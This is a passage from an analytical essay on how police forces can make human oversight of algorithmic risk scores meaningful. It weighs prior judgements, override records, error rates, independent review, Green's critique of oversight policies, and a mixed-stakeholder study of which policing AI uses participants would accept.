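Asking officers for their judgement before they see the tool's advice can also protect that judgement, because they have to think about the case before there is anything to copy. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen, cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's advice better after making a preliminary decision of their own.

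Officers who form a view before seeing the score may explain away any score that contradicts it, as the Douglas County teams did. Judging first may therefore preserve an officer's independence but make the tool less useful. A force could limit this by asking an officer who rejects a score to name a fact the tool doesn't capture, as Kent and colleagues recommend.

The procedure takes a few minutes per case, and an officer in a hurry can enter "medium" every time just to reach the score. A force could spot this by checking whether an officer's first grades ever vary. It can't use the procedure everywhere, because a deputy asked to stop a particular car, for example, has no earlier opinion of the driver to record. Warren and colleagues complain that people often govern criminal justice tools as a single category, although the tools differ widely in how they influence judgement.

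### Reasons, blame and time

If officers must give a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the tool, disagreeing no longer takes more effort than agreeing. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate. Requiring reasons for agreement seems to be even less studied. Officers would have to type more, and they would soon have a stock phrase. A force might do better to ask for reasons in a random tenth of agreements, so that officers have to be ready to explain any of them.

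Axon, whose software drafts police reports, has a cruder way to make officers read what is in front of them. The software can insert nonsense into a draft so that the officer has to find and remove it. Stanley doubts that Axon's safeguards are useful and says that police often don't switch them on. A force couldn't decently show officers false grades in real domestic abuse cases, but it could in training.

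Written reasons won't help much if officers expect an inquiry to ask only why they ignored a high score. A force could promise not to discipline anyone for an override that was reasonable on the facts known at the time, though officers may not believe the promise until the force has kept it after a death. There seems to be no trial of such a promise, and the evidence for it is indirect. Kentucky's judges became more lenient once they could put some of the blame on a recommendation, which suggests that blame affects decisions. Because the promise could also protect careless officers, the force should limit it to overrides whose reasons were recorded before anyone knew the outcome, and should itself remain liable, as Spain's interior ministry was in 2020.

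Officers also need time to form a judgement. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026), a guide for American agencies, includes "sufficient time" in its definition of meaningful human oversight, along with information, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. It doesn't specify how much time is sufficient. A force could cap the number of cases per shift, but it would have to pay for more supervisors or let some cases wait, which could endanger victims.

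A cap also uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save. For *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 investigators at a UK law enforcement agency. The investigators described very large volumes of data and wanted software mainly to reduce manual work. People seem to rely on automation more when they are rushed, so a cap should help. But an officer can still spend ten minutes on a case without questioning the score.

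### Error rates and override records

A screen that showed "high" could also show that 34 of every 100 suspects with this forecast went on to commit a serious offence (HART's figure for 2013). Adding this would take almost no effort, and it would correct an officer who assumed that "high" meant the suspect would probably commit such an offence. The investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar, and one preferred a tool that would indicate when its output was uncertain. But the software in that study was meant to analyse material about crimes already detected, where someone can often check whether the output is right.

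The evidence on forecasts is discouraging. In the recorded meetings, Douglas County's teams never discussed the similar figure on their screen. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which people who could see how a model worked became worse at catching its errors. A plain error rate might do better than the explanations tested in those experiments, but a force should check that it does before relying on it.

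Monitoring overrides is a more established idea. The Council on Criminal Justice wants agencies to log every override with the operator's reason and to publish how often overrides happen and why. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities. If a force also records whether each override raised or lowered the risk level and what happened next, it can look for officers like the few skilled judges Angelova and colleagues found, and learn what those officers notice.

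The override rate risks becoming a target. Green points out that regulators, including the ICO, have warned that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. A supervisor who hears that her agreement rate is too high could lower it by changing a few grades at random, which would make her decisions worse.

### Independent review

Officers can't find most of a tool's faults one case at a time, so the tool has to be tested as a whole. For any system that influences stops, arrests or detention, the Council on Criminal Justice recommends validation by experts with no ties to the vendor or the agency, and a full reassessment every year. Its *AI User Decision Framework* (2026, version with appendices) sets a six-month minimum for pilots. The Council also tells agencies to reconsider tools they already use by asking whether they would approve them today.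 Chicago's police department might have benefited from asking this about its list, which grew to almost 400,000 names.

The framework is weaker on the officer's role. It treats a system that makes decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review" as prohibited unless the agency can fix the problem. Almost every system allows for such review, whether or not anyone carries it out. Under the framework, staff also have to give reasons only when they depart from the output, so agreeing is easier. Agencies are free to ignore or adapt any of it. The hypothetical examples in the Council on Criminal Justice's *Critical Case Studies* (2026) cover police report writing, public defenders and prison classification, so police still have no worked example for a risk score.

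Small forces can't easily pay for independent experts. Stanford Law School (2026) assumes that fragmented agencies need pooled support. Its researchers initially leaned towards federal oversight, but now think coordination between federal, state and local bodies is more politically feasible. Reviewers will also need the records, which Social Finance's reviewers in Bristol couldn't get.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

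Green doubts that safeguards around the individual officer can be enough. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
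2. The condition protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct bad outputs.
3. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't.
4. The policies therefore make faulty tools look safe, and they shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff.

Human oversight is rarely the only condition. Several of the policies Green surveyed also require agencies to assess an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, and UK law now allows some police decisions without human involvement if other safeguards are in place. Green's description fits best where a force answers every criticism of a tool by saying that an officer decides.

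Correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A suspect can explain himself to a sergeant, and a court can ask the sergeant for reasons, even if the sergeant forecasts no better than the software. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that sound judgement by the official isn't enough, because the person being judged also needs room to understand, question and reshape the decision. An officer who presses Confirm without speaking to the suspect doesn't give him that room.

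Green's argument depends mainly on the claim that people can't oversee algorithms. He supports it partly with studies of judges and volunteers, and partly with evidence from London, where police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. He also sees a basic mismatch in adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then asking the same staff to check the predictions.

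Some evidence, including newer work, points the other way. Green acknowledges that Allegheny's screeners caught many errors. In the two later child protection trials, results improved when staff saw scores, although that doesn't prove they could spot a bad one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats oversight as a way to reduce risk and argues that its success depends on the system's design, the person and the working environment. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for the overseer: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. A screener with the family's records may meet all four, while a deputy with a one-line tip lacks the knowledge. The claim that people can't provide effective oversight is therefore too sweeping, and Green calls the upper limit of human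 oversight an open question. His argument that an agency should have to prove its oversight arrangement works is stronger.

The claim that oversight rules make bad tools easier to adopt is harder to show, because nobody knows which tools agencies would have rejected without those rules. Green's best example is *Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin court accepted the use of COMPAS partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that can't change any decision, and if the score can change decisions, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough to be used that way. A police force has the same problem if it defends its tool by saying that officers would have made the same decisions without it.

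Green describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The investigators did make mistakes, but they hadn't chosen the system, which the chief had said was wrong 96% of the time when used on its own.

Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, worries about the opposite excuse, that police will blame the machine. Vagle calls AI an "accountability sink" and argues that officers are prone to "cognitive surrender", accepting a system's answer instead of reasoning for themselves. The essay opens with Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman whom facial recognition software linked to a bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail, although she had proof that she was in Tennessee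 at the time of the fraud and had never been to North Dakota.

Vagle blames the software's opacity for much of this, but police could have checked where Lipps had been without understanding the algorithm. Vagle says such basic detective work would have cleared her. A risk score is harder to check because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. Vagle's evidence also comes mostly from facial recognition and chatbots, and the point about chatbots flattering their users doesn't apply to a fixed score. Vagle explains how surrender could happen in policing, but this evidence can't show how common it is among officers who use risk scores.

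Green's proposal would leave people involved in decisions but require an agency to justify a tool in writing and test how people use it, first with volunteers and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the tool. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council to approve surveillance technology. Green's proposal would make chiefs answer for choosing a tool. However, a laboratory test can't reproduce an officer's fear of an inquiry, and a council might approve a bad tool because it is popular.

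### Automating some decisions openly

The same evidence can support less human involvement. Overrides by US federal officers made a risk tool's predictions worse, and English forces grade domestic abuse cases very inconsistently. More discretion could make decisions less accurate and less consistent. If so, it might be better for forces to let software decide, say so openly and give people a right of appeal. A force would then have to defend its rule and couldn't defend a decision by saying that an officer had confirmed it.

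Green accepts this for some decisions, depending on how much discretion the decision needs and how far anyone can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

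Only people should decide whether to detain someone if the tool is as unreliable as HART. An appeal wouldn't undo the harm, because the person would usually have spent the night in a cell by then. Green adds that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask for a review. A victim who never learns that software graded her as low risk can't appeal against that grade.

Automation makes more sense where a mistake does little harm and officers can always do more than the software does. For example, software could book an extra safeguarding call for every victim above a risk threshold, while officers remained free to add anyone else. A false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary phone call. The force would still need to audit cases below the threshold, since officers might come to treat the lack of an automatic call as a sign that the victim is safe.

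### What a mixed group would accept

Green's proposal for public approval raises the question of what people would approve. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues brought together 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day in the UK. Small mixed groups discussed 13 uses of AI, with particular attention to racial bias, and rated each as low, medium or unacceptable risk. A medium rating meant police could use the AI only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks. The table covers five of the uses and leaves out groups that gave no rating.

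| Use of AI | Groups that said medium | Groups that said unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 3 | 2 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 3 | 0 |

Jorgensen and colleagues write that participants rejected three uses outright but were unanimous only in rejecting reoffending prediction. These three were the only uses with an average rating above medium. Participants objected to both the idea of predicting reoffending and its execution. They thought bias was built into the data and doubted that a prediction would prevent any crime.

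Groups that accepted victim prediction wanted it to be one factor among several, with officers fully accountable for the decision. Across all 13 uses, participants were more willing to accept tools that add information than tools that might displace an officer's judgement, and they strongly opposed decisions by software alone. This opposition is a problem for openly automating decisions, even where automation would be more accurate. But participants worked from short information sheets, which couldn't show how much a tool changes officers' decisions in practice. A force would need a blind comparison or a randomised trial to measure that.

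The ratings don't represent public opinion. The organisers recruited mainly through networks connected to the Police Race Action Plan, a national programme on racial disparities, so people who refuse to work with the police were missing. All the groups also considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected later ratings. Jorgensen and colleagues say that citing their work as support for adopting any technology would be a misuse of it.

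Participants also suggested using reoffending tools to identify what would help a particular person not to offend again, which might be housing, a job or treatment. A custody sergeant who sees only the word "high" doesn't learn what the person needs. Probation staff in England and Wales already ask about some of these needs when they complete OASys, and use the answers to plan supervision.
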